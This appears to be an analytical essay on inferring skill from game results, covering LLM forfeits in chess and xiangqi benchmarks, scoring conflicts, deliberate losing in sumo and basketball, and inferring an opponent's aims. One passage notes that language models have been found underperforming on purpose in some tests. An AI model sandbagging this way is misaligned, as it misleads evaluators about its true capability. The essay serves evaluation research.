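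If the matches were spread evenly, each model would have played each game only about 40 times, too few to estimate its reliability or proficiency precisely. The framework therefore describes all the models and games with a small set of underlying skills, and uses the same skills to estimate both reliability and proficiency. A model's results in one game then help to estimate both in another. Using the same skills for both is reasonable if one weakness, such as losing track of the board, causes both illegal moves and bad ones.

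Researchers can use the fitted skills to rank the models and see which have similar profiles. The skills can also predict performance on other tasks, such as solving mathematical problems. This suggests that they reflect something that matters outside the games, but it needn't be strategic skill, because mathematics tests also reward a model that works carefully and gives its answer in the required form.

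### Losing to a random player

In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), language models each played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. On each turn, a model could retrieve the board, retrieve a list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action, or used ten exchanges without moving. The table covers the 44 models that scored above zero and separates reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from the rest.

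| Share of games | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Drawn | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Won | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Score in completed games, with draws as half | 80% | 46% |

Nearly all the losses were failures to follow instructions. The last row, calculated from the others, shows that the non-reasoning models also did no better than a random player in the games they completed. If they had completed every game, their average score would probably have risen from 13 per cent to about 46 per cent, still short of an even result.

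Two of the reasoning models resemble X and Y. DeepSeek-R1 forfeited 18 of its 30 games, won seven and drew five, for an overall score of 32 per cent. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its low setting, forfeited 11, won three and drew 16, for 37 per cent. o3-mini ranked higher, but in completed games DeepSeek-R1 scored 79 per cent and o3-mini 58 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's figure comes from only 12 games, and those may have been its easier ones.

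Another experiment supports the view that DeepSeek-R1 was held back by its unreliability. Kolasani and colleagues had reasoning models that struggled to follow instructions, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, suggest answers to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote the final answer. GPT-4.1-mini follows instructions well but won no games when it worked only with copies of itself. The combination completed every game and won far more often than the reasoning models did alone.

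A simpler harness helped too. When the prompt always included the board and the legal moves, so that making a move was the only action available, o4-mini on its low setting improved from 73.3 to 96.7 per cent. Some of that gain may have come from better moves as well as fewer forfeits.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, also found models rated below a random player, and attribute this mainly to forfeits. Qwen3-235B-A22B was rated 1483 and the random player 1524, a difference well within the margin of error. But in a separate test on single positions, the model chose one of the chess engine's top three moves 25 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the random player. It also failed to give a legal move in about 10 per cent of the positions, even with the legal moves listed in its prompt. The random player chooses worse moves, but it can make up for this by never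 making an illegal one.

### Forfeits in winning positions

Newer models still forfeit. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduced XiangqiBench, a test of 119 Chinese chess endgames. The model can force checkmate in every one, but has to do so against a strong engine. Twelve models tried each position three times in each of two settings, for a total of 357 trials per model in each setting. In the "sighted" setting, the model saw the current board and the legal moves at every step. In the "restricted" setting, it saw the board once and then had to keep track of the moves.

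| How the trial ended | Sighted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Model won | 178 | 78 |
| Model lost on the board | 3,124 | 2,777 |
| Model forfeited | 142 | 1,184 |
| Model resigned | 756 | 135 |
| Repetition or move limit | 84 | 110 |

Two models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5, account for more than half of the restricted forfeits. Mistral Large 3 forfeited 310 of its 357 trials before making a move, and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited 313 of its 357. The prompt partly caused this, because it described the normal starting position of a full game although the first message showed an endgame. In this setting, 70.5 per cent of all the first-turn moves that the software rejected would have been legal only from the normal starting position.

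Chai and colleagues later corrected the prompt and retested the two strongest models on positions they had already solved in the sighted setting. Without board updates or extra commands, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 42 per cent of these trials, up from 20 per cent in the original restricted setting, and GPT-5.5 won 38 per cent, up from 9.5 per cent. Much of the apparent difficulty of playing from memory therefore came from the prompt and the feedback.

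Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 did not take part in this second test, but their sighted results suggest that a better prompt would not have won them many games. They forfeited only about 1 per cent of their sighted trials, yet each won just three of 357. Qwen 3.7 Max, by contrast, forfeited 25.5 per cent of its sighted trials, mostly by giving no command, and won 6.2 per cent, while GPT-5.5 never forfeited this way and won 9.0 per cent. Leaving out the forfeited trials raises Qwen's win rate to 8.3 per cent, which closes most of the gap with GPT-5.5.

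Resignations, which ended 40 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unsuccessful sighted trials, are harder to classify. Resigning a lost position is an ordinary loss and counts against the player's proficiency. If the position was still winning, the player either misjudged it or gave up for some other reason. Evaluators can use an engine to check whether the position was lost, but not to find out why the model resigned.

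### When the opponent fails

Every forfeit in a two-player game also gives the opponent a win. If B fails in 40 per cent of its games and A never fails, A's win rate is

0.4 + 0.6 × A's win rate in completed games

If B forfeits 40 per cent of its games against A, and the two are equally good in completed games, A will win 70 per cent overall, which looks like a lead of 147 Elo points. An opponent that won only one in ten of its completed games against B would win 46 per cent overall.

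Suppose A beats B 8–2, but B forfeited five of the games A won. In the five games they completed, A won 3–2. The 95 per cent interval for A's win rate in completed games is about 15 to 95 per cent, compared with 44 to 97 per cent for the full record.

*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition in which this happened often. Seventy-six teams entered 944 agents in four games, including Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf. The top agent in the division for small models made errors in only 4 of its 130 final-stage games of Secret Mafia, but its opponents made errors in 129 of them. An opponent's error ended 61 of the games. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12, which left little time for deception or deduction.

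The agent deserves some credit for avoiding errors that its rivals kept making, but its rank is weak evidence that it was good at Mafia. *MINDGAMES* suggests that a high rank mainly reflects an ability to survive other players' failures when more than about 30 per cent of games contain an error and the typical failed game ends less than halfway through its expected length. These thresholds come from only four games, so they are rough guides.

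A contest without forfeits can also hide unreliable play. In the competition's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where players choose to cooperate with or betray one another, the software replaced every invalid choice with "cooperate". No game ended early, but a model that made a typing error when choosing to betray its rivals could be recorded as cooperating, and the error would look like a strategic choice.

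### Uneven play

A player can also complete a game validly but play far below its usual standard, for instance because it misread the board halfway through. This widens the range of strengths that fit a record. Suppose A wins 80 per cent of a very long match against B, and always wins when B collapses. At least three explanations fit:

- B never collapses, and A wins 80 per cent of their games because it is much stronger.
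- B collapses in half the games, and A wins 60 per cent of the rest.
- B collapses in two-thirds of the games, and A wins only 40 per cent of the rest, so B is the stronger player when it plays normally.

More games would give a more precise estimate of the 80 per cent figure, but they wouldn't show which explanation is right. Evaluators need to look at the moves for that. If engine analysis shows that B usually plays well but makes a few enormous blunders, the second or third explanation is more likely than the first.

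A model's play can vary a lot even from the same starting position. In XiangqiBench's sighted setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro won at least one of its three trials on 46 positions, but won all three on only seven. A single trial would often have given the wrong impression of whether it could win a position.

Bad spells can also come in clusters, for example when a server is slow all afternoon. The games are then not independent, and the usual margins of error are too narrow. If evaluators play the games in sessions of m games each, and the results within a session have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

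1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten games per session and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. A hundred games then contain about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the margin of error nearly doubles. Spreading the same number of games over more sessions reduces the margin of error.

### When forfeits should count

Whether to count a forfeit depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone choosing a system to deploy should count forfeits, because a crash leaves the user without a result whatever its cause. Their test should use the same harness and time limits as the real application. If the claim is about strategy, forfeits should not count as losses, but the evaluator should still report how many there were.

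| What ended the game | Score for a deployed system | Score for a claim about strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answer | Loss | Leave out |
| Illegal move | Loss | Depends on the cause |
| Model ran out of time | Loss | Leave out, unless the claim includes speed |
| Server or harness fault | Loss if users would face the same fault, otherwise replay | Replay |
| Resignation | Loss | Loss if the position was lost, otherwise examine separately |

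Illegal moves in chess are difficult to interpret because they can have different causes. A model may write a good move in the wrong notation, which is a formatting error, or try to move a knight it lost ten moves ago, which shows that it has failed to track the position. Tracking the position is part of playing chess, so the second error should count against a claim that the model can play unaided. It matters less if the claim is only that the model chooses good moves when given the current position.

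Kolasani and colleagues changed their rule for timeouts to suit the purpose of each test. They left out games with timeouts when they studied how the models behaved against a random player, but counted them when the models played a chess engine, to imitate real use. Chai and colleagues excluded trials that ended in connection errors or timeouts. They also left three models out of the results because of login failures and timeouts, instead of scoring the missing trials as losses.

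Leaving out forfeits can make a player look stronger than it is if it tends to fail when it is losing, whether by accident or on purpose. Suppose a model would win 50 games out of 100, but crashes in 30 of the 50 that it would lose. Its record in completed games is 50 wins and 20 losses, a win rate of 71 per cent. If an engine can evaluate the positions in which the model crashed, evaluators can score those games by the engine's estimates. Otherwise they can give a range by counting all the unfinished games first as losses and then as wins, which here gives 50 to 80 per cent.

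## What if a player is not trying to win?

A player's record can be misleading if its objective differs from the one the contest scores, even if it finishes every game and obeys every rule. For example, it may try only to win, even by one point, while an analyst judges it by points. It may also be trying to protect its chips, entertain its opponent or lose.

### Safe moves that look like mistakes

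In Go, the player with more territory at the end wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Suppose a program leads by 12 points and is choosing between a move that keeps the whole lead and wins 95 per cent of the time, and one that gives up 4 points but wins 99 per cent of the time. A program that maximises its chance of winning will play the second move, and an analyst who grades moves by points will record a 4-point mistake.

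*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers took 200 games that human professionals had played since 2016 and 200 games between programs in open computer tournaments. They used KataGo, with 1,000 visits per position, to grade the first 200 moves of each game. They counted a move as an error if it lost more than 3 points compared with KataGo's best move. They then repeated the count using only contested positions, in which each side had at least a 10 per cent chance of winning.

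| Positions graded | Programs' error rate | Professionals' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Contested only | 2.1% | 4.4% |

Over whole games, the programs seem to make more than four times as many errors as the professionals, but in contested positions they make fewer than half as many.

Cerioli and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. A program that is far ahead plays safe moves like the one in the example. A program that is far behind often plays on and tries hopeless invasions, where a professional would resign. If only winning matters, this is reasonable, since losing by 40 points is no worse than losing by 20. The final margins fit this account. KataGo estimated the median lead at the end of a game at 12.4 points for professionals and 70.5 for programs. But part of that gap comes from the custom of resigning, which keeps the professionals' worst positions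 out of the record. The error rates also don't show how much each cause contributed.

The comparison in contested positions has weaknesses too. The programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so 2.1 per cent is an average over a very mixed group. The researchers also cut each game at the first point where one side's chance of winning passed 90 per cent. Games between programs reached that point early, while every professional game was still contested at move 35. Professionals make almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate approaches 15 per cent around moves 170 to 190. The programs' low average could therefore partly reflect a larger share of easy opening positions. Their error rate stayed low later in the game, which counts against this explanation, but few of their games remained in the sample by then. KataGo may also favour programs built like itself.

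These weaknesses make it less certain that the programs were more accurate than the professionals. They hardly affect the other finding, that most of the programs' apparent errors came in positions that were already nearly decided. Ranking the two groups by points lost over whole games would have put the professionals far ahead, because the programs were not trying to save points.

### What language models are told to pursue

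Game Arena's poker prompt tells language models to maximise their expected winnings, so that they do not pursue another aim, such as protecting their chips. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also specified the goal in their other two games. The chess prompt tells the model to play its strongest move, because a model could reasonably take "let's play chess" as an invitation to a friendly game. The Werewolf prompt puts the team's victory above the player's own survival, because a villager may have to sacrifice itself to expose a werewolf.

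Scores can conflict with these objectives. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also measured how often players with important roles in Werewolf survived, but this penalises a player for a sacrifice that wins the game. They measured voting accuracy too, but a player who has worked out who the werewolves are may lose marks by voting for someone else to hide what it knows. The researchers decided that neither measure was a good guide to a model's strength.

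Giving a model an objective does not guarantee that the model pursues it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was given one at poker and still folded too often. The instruction makes it less likely that the model was deliberately protecting its chips, but its record does not rule that out.

Even when players pursue the stated objective, their ranking can depend on how results are counted. Grok 4 came third in Game Arena's poker, winning 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its best result was against GPT-5 mini, the weakest player, which it beat in 90 per cent of their matches. A single opponent like this can have a large effect on an average. Grok 4 would have had the same average if it had won about 244 big blinds per 100 hands from GPT-5 mini and broken even against the other eight. The chip total is the fairer measure of Grok 4's play because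 the prompt asked for chips, but someone choosing an entrant for a knockout tournament, where each match counts once, would care more about how many opponents it had a winning record against.

The same conflict appears in GENSTRAT, the test that uses newly generated card games. Shadarevian and colleagues told models to maximise their expected chips and ranked them by chips won. When they ranked them by deals won instead, leaving out ties, the rank correlation with the first ranking was only 0.77. The second ranking favoured models that won often but by little. Suppose a player wins one chip in each of seven deals and loses four in each of three. Its win rate of 70 per cent implies a lead of 147 Elo points, yet it loses half a chip per deal on average.

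Other checks in the study suggest that a correlation of 0.77 reflects a large change in the ranking. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked the models by chips using only 12 of the 50 games, chosen at random, the correlation with the full ranking was typically 0.94. With only five games, it was typically 0.89. Redefining success therefore changed the ranking more than dropping 90% of the games usually did.

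The ranking by deals won doesn't show which model would be best at winning deals. If the models had been told to win as many deals as possible, they would probably have played differently, for example by taking small, safe profits instead of risking a loss to win a large pot. To find out which model is best at this, evaluators would have to change the instruction and rerun the games.

### Losing on purpose

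In all these cases the players were at least trying to do well by some measure related to the score. But sometimes a player gains by losing. The best evidence of this comes from human players, because researchers can often work out what each result is worth to them.

In professional sumo wrestling, each wrestler in the top ranks fights 15 bouts per tournament. A wrestler with at least eight wins is certain to rise in the rankings, and a wrestler with seven or fewer drops. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) calculates that the eighth win is worth about 11 places, while any other win is worth about three, and values each place at roughly $3,000 a year. For a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses, the last bout is worth about $33,000. An opponent who already has eight wins gives up only about $10,000 by losing, so both can benefit if the opponent loses on purpose in exchange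 for something.

Duggan and Levitt examined more than 32,000 bouts, almost every one fought in the top ranks between January 1989 and January 2000. They found that 12.2 per cent of wrestlers finished a tournament with seven wins and 26.0 per cent with eight. If all wrestlers were equally good and their results independent, each share would be 19.6 per cent.

The researchers then looked at bouts in which only one wrestler still needed a win to reach eight. They compared his results with what his record predicted and, in the strictest version, with other bouts between the same two men. On the final day, the wrestler who needed the win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The gap was about 15 points the day before and 11 points the day before that. Four days before the end, there was no reliable difference.

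If the two wrestlers are equal, fixing a bout raises the chance of the agreed result from 50 to 100 per cent. An excess of 25 points would then mean that half of these final-day bouts were fixed:

excess wins = share of bouts fixed × 50 points

The calculation assumes that fixing explains the whole excess. The obvious alternative is that a wrestler who needs the win tries harder. Duggan and Levitt tested this in several ways:

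- When the same two men next met, the one who had lost won unusually often, as if the other were repaying a favour. By the meeting after that, their results were back to normal.
- The excess disappeared when the media were paying close attention to allegations of fixing. A wrestler who was simply trying harder would have had no reason to stop.
- Success in these bouts rose over a wrestler's career but fell in his last year, when he had little time left to return a favour.
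- Two former wrestlers had publicly named colleagues whom they considered corrupt or honest. Those named as corrupt did extremely well when they needed an eighth win, and those named as honest did no better than usual.

Duggan and Levitt also found that wrestlers who needed the win succeeded more often against opponents they had met many times before. That fits an exchange of favours, which requires some trust. Extra effort could explain the 25 points, but it does not readily explain the rest of the pattern. The sumo authorities dismissed such allegations at the time, but in 2011 they cancelled a tournament after police found text messages in which wrestlers arranged results.

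The method can detect fixing across many bouts without identifying which bouts were fixed. If half of the final-day bouts were fixed and the rest were even, the wrestler who needed the win would have won 75 out of 100. Fifty of those wins would be fixed and 25 honest, but you couldn't tell them apart from the list of results.

In a second case, from basketball, the league itself changed teams' incentive to lose. Teams in the NBA, the main North American league, choose new players in an annual draft, and teams with poor records tend to choose early. A team that can no longer reach the playoffs may therefore gain by losing its remaining games. In *Losing to Win* (2002), the economists Beck Taylor and Justin Trogdon compared three seasons with different draft rules to see whether eliminated teams lost more often than the venue and the quality of the two teams would predict.

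| Season | Draft rule for teams outside the playoffs | Could another loss help? | More losses than expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Worst records choose first, with a coin toss for first pick | Yes | Yes |
| 1984–85 | Lottery with equal chances for all seven teams | No | No |
| 1989–90 | Lottery in which the worst of 11 teams gets 11 of 66 chances and the best gets one | Yes | Yes |

Eliminated teams also had innocent reasons for losing in 1984–85, such as low morale or a wish to try out young players, yet the extra losses disappeared that season. Three seasons are a small sample, and other things about the league changed between them, so the evidence is less detailed than in sumo. It also concerns teams, not individual athletes. If a manager rests the best players, those on the court may try as hard as they can and still lose, so the team's record reflects the manager's objective.

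Both studies relied on knowing what a loss was worth and on seeing the results change when that value or the risk of exposure changed. Neither could have reached its conclusion from one defeat, or from many defeats under constant incentives. Researchers have found that language models also underperform on purpose in some tests. Their incentives are harder to establish than a wrestler's, and a theorem shows that it is not generally possible to separate a player's aims from its ability by observing behaviour alone.

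### What a loss and a win can establish

Losing on purpose is easy in most games, because a player who can recognise a good move can usually choose a bad one. A weak player can't beat a strong one who is trying simply by wanting to. The two results are therefore different kinds of evidence about capability, which is what a player can do when it is trying. Under the same conditions,

expected win rate in the games played ≤ expected win rate when trying to win

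A player that always tries to win makes the two sides equal. If it sometimes has another aim, the left side can fall as far as zero while the right side stays the same. A loss therefore sets no upper limit on capability unless there is separate evidence that the player was trying. (The inequality assumes that trying doesn't make a player worse. It can, as when a golfer thinks too hard about a short putt, but this is a smaller problem than deliberate losing.)

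After A's 8–2 win, the 95 per cent interval for B's win rate runs from 3 to 56 per cent, but this only describes how often B wins when it plays as it did in the match. If B may not have been trying to win, it might have been able to win more than 56 per cent of games against A, perhaps nine in ten. The lower figure of 3 per cent still holds as a minimum for what B could achieve, provided that A was trying to win the games it lost.

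When a player loses on purpose, neither the loss nor the opponent's win proves anything about ability. The sumo wrestlers who needed an eighth win would have won about 75 per cent of their final-day bouts against equal opponents, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points. Treating that lead as a lower limit on their ability would have credited them with a large advantage they did not have.

A win sets a lower limit on what the winner can do against the standard of play it faced. The opponent doesn't have to be trying its hardest, as long as the evaluator knows how well it played. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, for example, matched their chess models against Stockfish at several skill levels to estimate ratings on an outside scale. At a low skill level, Stockfish chooses weaker moves on purpose. An evaluator can't judge its full strength from its losses at that setting, but a model that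 beats it repeatedly has shown that it can beat an opponent of that standard. The estimates were less reliable for models whose strength fell outside the range of the engine settings.

The lower limit on capability also depends on how the player won and how often. One win at poker may be luck, and a player can win without playing well if the opponent forfeits, a chess engine helps or the judge is deceived. Even a long run of valid wins supports a lower limit only against those opponents and under those conditions. For example, the adversary that beat KataGo at Go still played like a beginner against people.

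A's wins over B do not show that A is stronger if B was not trying to win, so the claim that A is better needs evidence about B's effort. Evaluators can avoid some of this difficulty by judging A's moves directly. If A repeatedly finds the only good move in hard positions, that shows skill whether or not B was trying. But an opponent that is trying to lose may never create a hard position, and playing well in easy positions shows very little about A's skill.

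## What does a run of defeats show when the opponent's aims and reliability are unknown?

A losing player often knows much less about the opponent than an evaluator would. Suppose a person, B, has lost ten games in a row to a program, A, in an online war game where each side tries to capture the other's capital. She doesn't know who built A, what it is trying to do, or how often it breaks down. A may be the better strategist, or it may have access to parts of the map that the game hides from her. She may also be making the same mistake every time, such as sending her army out too early.

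### Ten losses by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far the ten losses should change B's mind. To compare two explanations, she multiplies the odds she gave them before the games by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the losses under the first explanation ÷ chance under the second)

The game has no draws, so B has a 0.5 chance of losing each game if the players are equal. Suppose the chance is 0.8 under each of the other explanations: A is the better strategist, A has a hidden advantage, or B repeats one mistake. If the games are independent, the chance of ten straight losses is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, for equal players, and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, under each of the other explanations. The losses are therefore about 110 times as likely under each of those explanations as under equality.

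Between any two of those three, the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. If B initially thought a hidden advantage was twice as likely as better strategy, she should still think so after ten losses. Twenty losses would raise the odds against equality to about 12,000 to 1 but wouldn't change the 2 to 1 odds between a hidden advantage and better strategy.

The figure of 0.8 was chosen only for convenience. If B instead treated every loss rate from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely under each of the three explanations, ten losses would favour each of them over equality by about 186 to 1, but still wouldn't distinguish between the three. The losses can distinguish between them if B expects different loss rates. For example, if she expected to lose 90 per cent of games under a hidden advantage and 80 per cent under better strategy, ten losses would favour the hidden advantage by about 3 to 1. But that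 result would depend on her guess about the size of the advantage.

Repetition therefore rules out luck, provided the ten games weren't copies of one another, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

A may also be unreliable. If it wins every game when it works properly but breaks down in one game out of five, it is much stronger than B's loss rate of 0.8 suggests. Ten wins in a row by A don't rule this out, so if B wins the eleventh game, she should check whether A crashed or forfeited before she credits her own play.

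### Any behaviour fits any aim

Watching A for longer would not necessarily tell B what it is trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two hidden parts. A reward function, R, represents what an agent wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. A planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, π, which is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation:

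p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy and tries to infer the planner and the agent's aims from it.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores its reward function and always produces π. If A has this planner, its play is consistent with wanting to win, to lose or to collect gold. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and could predict every move, so watching more games would not show which of these A wants.

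A planner that ignores its aims seems contrived, and the natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, in any reasonable programming language, three trivial pairs are close to the simplest possible:

- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero for everything
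- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function reversed

These trivial pairs are short because any pair that produces the policy must contain enough information to generate it, and they add only a few instructions to that. None of them shows what the agent wants in any ordinary sense.

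Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complicated, because it has to include a detailed account of human biases. One objection is that the reasonable pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce very complicated behaviour.

Their result about reversed aims doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite. It follows that

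−p(−R) = p(R) = π

An explanation of a player's behaviour still predicts the same behaviour if both the aims and the planning are reversed, and it becomes only slightly longer. A player that loses every game as efficiently as possible may be playing flawlessly to lose, or trying to win and getting every decision exactly wrong. Likewise, a program that always picks the move that makes defeat least likely can be described as a good planner that treats defeat as a penalty, or as a perverse planner that treats defeat as a reward and always picks the lowest reward available.

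Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about AI systems that would learn what people want by watching them. They did not themselves use the theorem to interpret an opponent in a contest.

People do judge each other's aims, though, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which aims are likely and roughly what counts as sensible behaviour. People can't have learned these from observation alone. In a contest, such assumptions can rule out many explanations of a player's behaviour, because the rules define a win and a prize gives most players a reason to want one. The theorem also covers only what an observer can infer from behaviour, and an evaluator may have other evidence. If developers trained a program by rewarding it for capturing capitals, for example, their records are evidence about its aims. Someone running a tournament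 between well-documented programs can therefore judge their aims much better than B can judge her opponent's, since she has only the rules and her ten defeats.

### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) describes three ways a player could predict a chess computer's moves, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, the player would trace the electrical signals through the machine, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions, but Dennett notes that the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to do this. From the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer has certain goals and information, and works out which move would be most rational given them. Dennett does not think it matters here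 whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, because the predictions are the same either way.

The predictions depend on the goals and information that the player assumes. In Dennett's example, they may depend on whether the computer has information about the player's weaknesses, such as an inability to see four moves ahead or a fondness for exchanging knights for bishops. A prediction can also fail because several moves are equally good, the player isn't skilled enough to find the best one, or the machine malfunctions or has a design flaw.

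A single surprising move therefore doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Dennett observes that when such predictions fail, people revise their ideas about what the other side knows or wants before they question its rationality. Suppose A leaves its capital undefended. B might think A can see that her army is far away, or doesn't care about its capital, before she considers that A has blundered.

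Yudkowsky (2008) asks in *Belief in Intelligence* what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell their styles apart, so he would predict the same move from either in any given position. But he still predicts that the game will probably end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

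In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can confidently predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict any of the turns. To predict the arrival, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

Someone's prediction about a friend's drive would fail if they were wrong about what the friend wanted, however well the friend drove. Similarly, if Kasparov were playing a child he wanted to encourage, anyone who bet on him to win could lose their money, even though he was as skilled as ever.

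Even without knowing A's aim, B can predict that she will probably lose the eleventh game. After ten losses, she should put the chance at about 80 per cent, whichever explanation is right. That forecast assumes nothing changes. She needs to know A's aim to predict what would happen on a different map or for a different prize.

Readers of the essay discussed whether a predictable result is always a sign of intelligence. One objected that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, yet the ball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that we can predict where the ball will end up from how it behaves at each point along the way, without referring to its destination.

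B's defeats may be like the pinball. If she always sends her army out too early, almost any opponent that marches forward will take her capital, whether or not it has a plan. She could test this by repeatedly changing her play. If A keeps finding different ways to win, A is probably pursuing something that involves her defeat. A third reader gives the example of a thermostat set to 20 degrees. It switches the heating on and off at times nobody can predict, but the temperature stays the same, and this steady result from varying actions is a sign that something is controlling the temperature.

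When aims are unknown, even ideal players may be unable to predict each other. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, start with matching pennies, a game in which two players each turn a coin to heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, each player should choose heads half the time and can correctly predict the other's probabilities.

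Foster and Young then replace the dollar with ice cream, a milkshake, a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall. Neither player knows how much the other values each prize. If the player who wants a match predicts that her opponent will play tails, she will play tails for certain. If he is good at predicting her, he will foresee this and play heads, so her prediction will be wrong.

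Both predictions could be right only if at least one player chose at random. But a strictly rational player chooses at random only when the two choices are worth exactly the same to him. If his values can be any numbers within a range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so in every round at least one player makes a bad prediction. This version of the argument assumes that the players think only about the current round. Foster and Young prove that there are games in which the problem remains no matter how far ahead the players look or how they learn from earlier rounds.

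The result applies to certain games and to players who always take the better option, however small the difference. An outside observer may still find stable averages over many rounds, so the result doesn't stop B from estimating how often A wins. But she can't count on learning to predict A's moves just by playing more rounds, because A may be responding to her as well.

### Choosing a test

B can learn more if she assumes that A is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work on agents that always choose the best action for their aims. By watching such an agent in enough different environments, an observer can work out its reward function, apart from harmless differences such as doubling every reward. B therefore has a reason to change the conditions of the match instead of playing more games under the old ones.

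The table shows how often B should expect to lose after each change, compared with before. "Another aim" means that A is pursuing something other than victory and happens to defeat B in the process.

| Change | Better strategist | Hidden advantage | Repeated mistake | Another aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B changes her play | As often | As often | Less often | Usually as often |
| Players swap sides of the map | As often | Less often, if the advantage comes with the side | As often | Usually as often |
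| Both get equal time, information and equipment | As often | Less often | As often | Usually as often |
| Other players of B's standard replace her | They lose as often | They lose as often | They lose less often | They usually lose as often |
| The stakes change | As often | As often | As often | Possibly much less often |

The easiest test for B is to change her own play, because she needs nobody's cooperation. Suppose she plays ten more games and keeps her army at home for longer. Her chance of losing each game should fall to 0.5 if the early attack was the whole problem, but stay at 0.8 if A is the better strategist or has a hidden advantage. The next table gives the probabilities of all four explanations after two possible results, assuming she originally considered them equally likely.

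| Explanation | Before any games | After ten losses | If she then loses 5 of 10 | If she then loses 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The players are equal | 25% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| A is the better strategist | 25% | 33.2% | 8.8% | 46.6% |
| A has a hidden advantage | 25% | 33.2% | 8.8% | 46.6% |
| B repeats one mistake | 25% | 33.2% | 81.7% | 6.8% |

Unlike the first ten games, the second set can distinguish the repeated mistake from the other explanations. Five losses in ten favour the mistake over better strategy by about 9 to 1, while eight losses favour better strategy by about 7 to 1. Better strategy and a hidden advantage are still equally likely, because this test doesn't affect either of them.

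Suppose B loses eight of the ten games. She then keeps her new style of play but moves the match to a server that gives both sides the same view and the same time, much as DeepMind did when it restricted AlphaStar. If she again loses eight of ten, the probability that A is the better strategist rises to about 86 per cent, and the probability of a hidden advantage falls to about 12 per cent.

These calculations assume that each change does exactly what B intends. Her new style may have a different flaw, in which case she could keep losing 80 per cent of games even though the early attack was a mistake. She could check this by trying both styles against other opponents. The players who replace her may share her mistake, for instance if they all learned from the same guide. A may also be learning from the games, or its owner may have given it new instructions. B can allow for this by alternating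 games under the old and new conditions, so that a gradual change in A affects both about equally.

Equalising conditions also requires deciding what belongs to the player. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay distinguished wealth from intelligence by imagining an agent moved to a new environment, where its wealth may change but its intelligence stays the same. The reader added that the line can be a matter of convention, as when someone's usual sharpness depends on a certain food. If A keeps a perfect record of every army it has seen, B has to decide whether that record is part of A's skill or equipment that she should have too.

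To choose between tests, B can calculate how much each game would tell her. If p is her chance of losing under the true explanation, and q is her chance under a rival, each game adds on average

p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true explanation. When p and q are equal, this is zero, which is why more games under the original conditions can't separate the three explanations. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.5, it is 0.19, so B would need about 16 games on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the new server removed only part of a hidden advantage, so that q was 0.7, she would need about 116.

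No test of behaviour can distinguish an explanation from its exact reverse. Suppose A is either a good player that wants to win or a perverse one that wants to lose but always picks the move that serves its aim worst. Both would make the same move in every position, even after the stakes change. B can reject the second description only by assuming that nobody would build or train such a player.

### Defeats as a by-product

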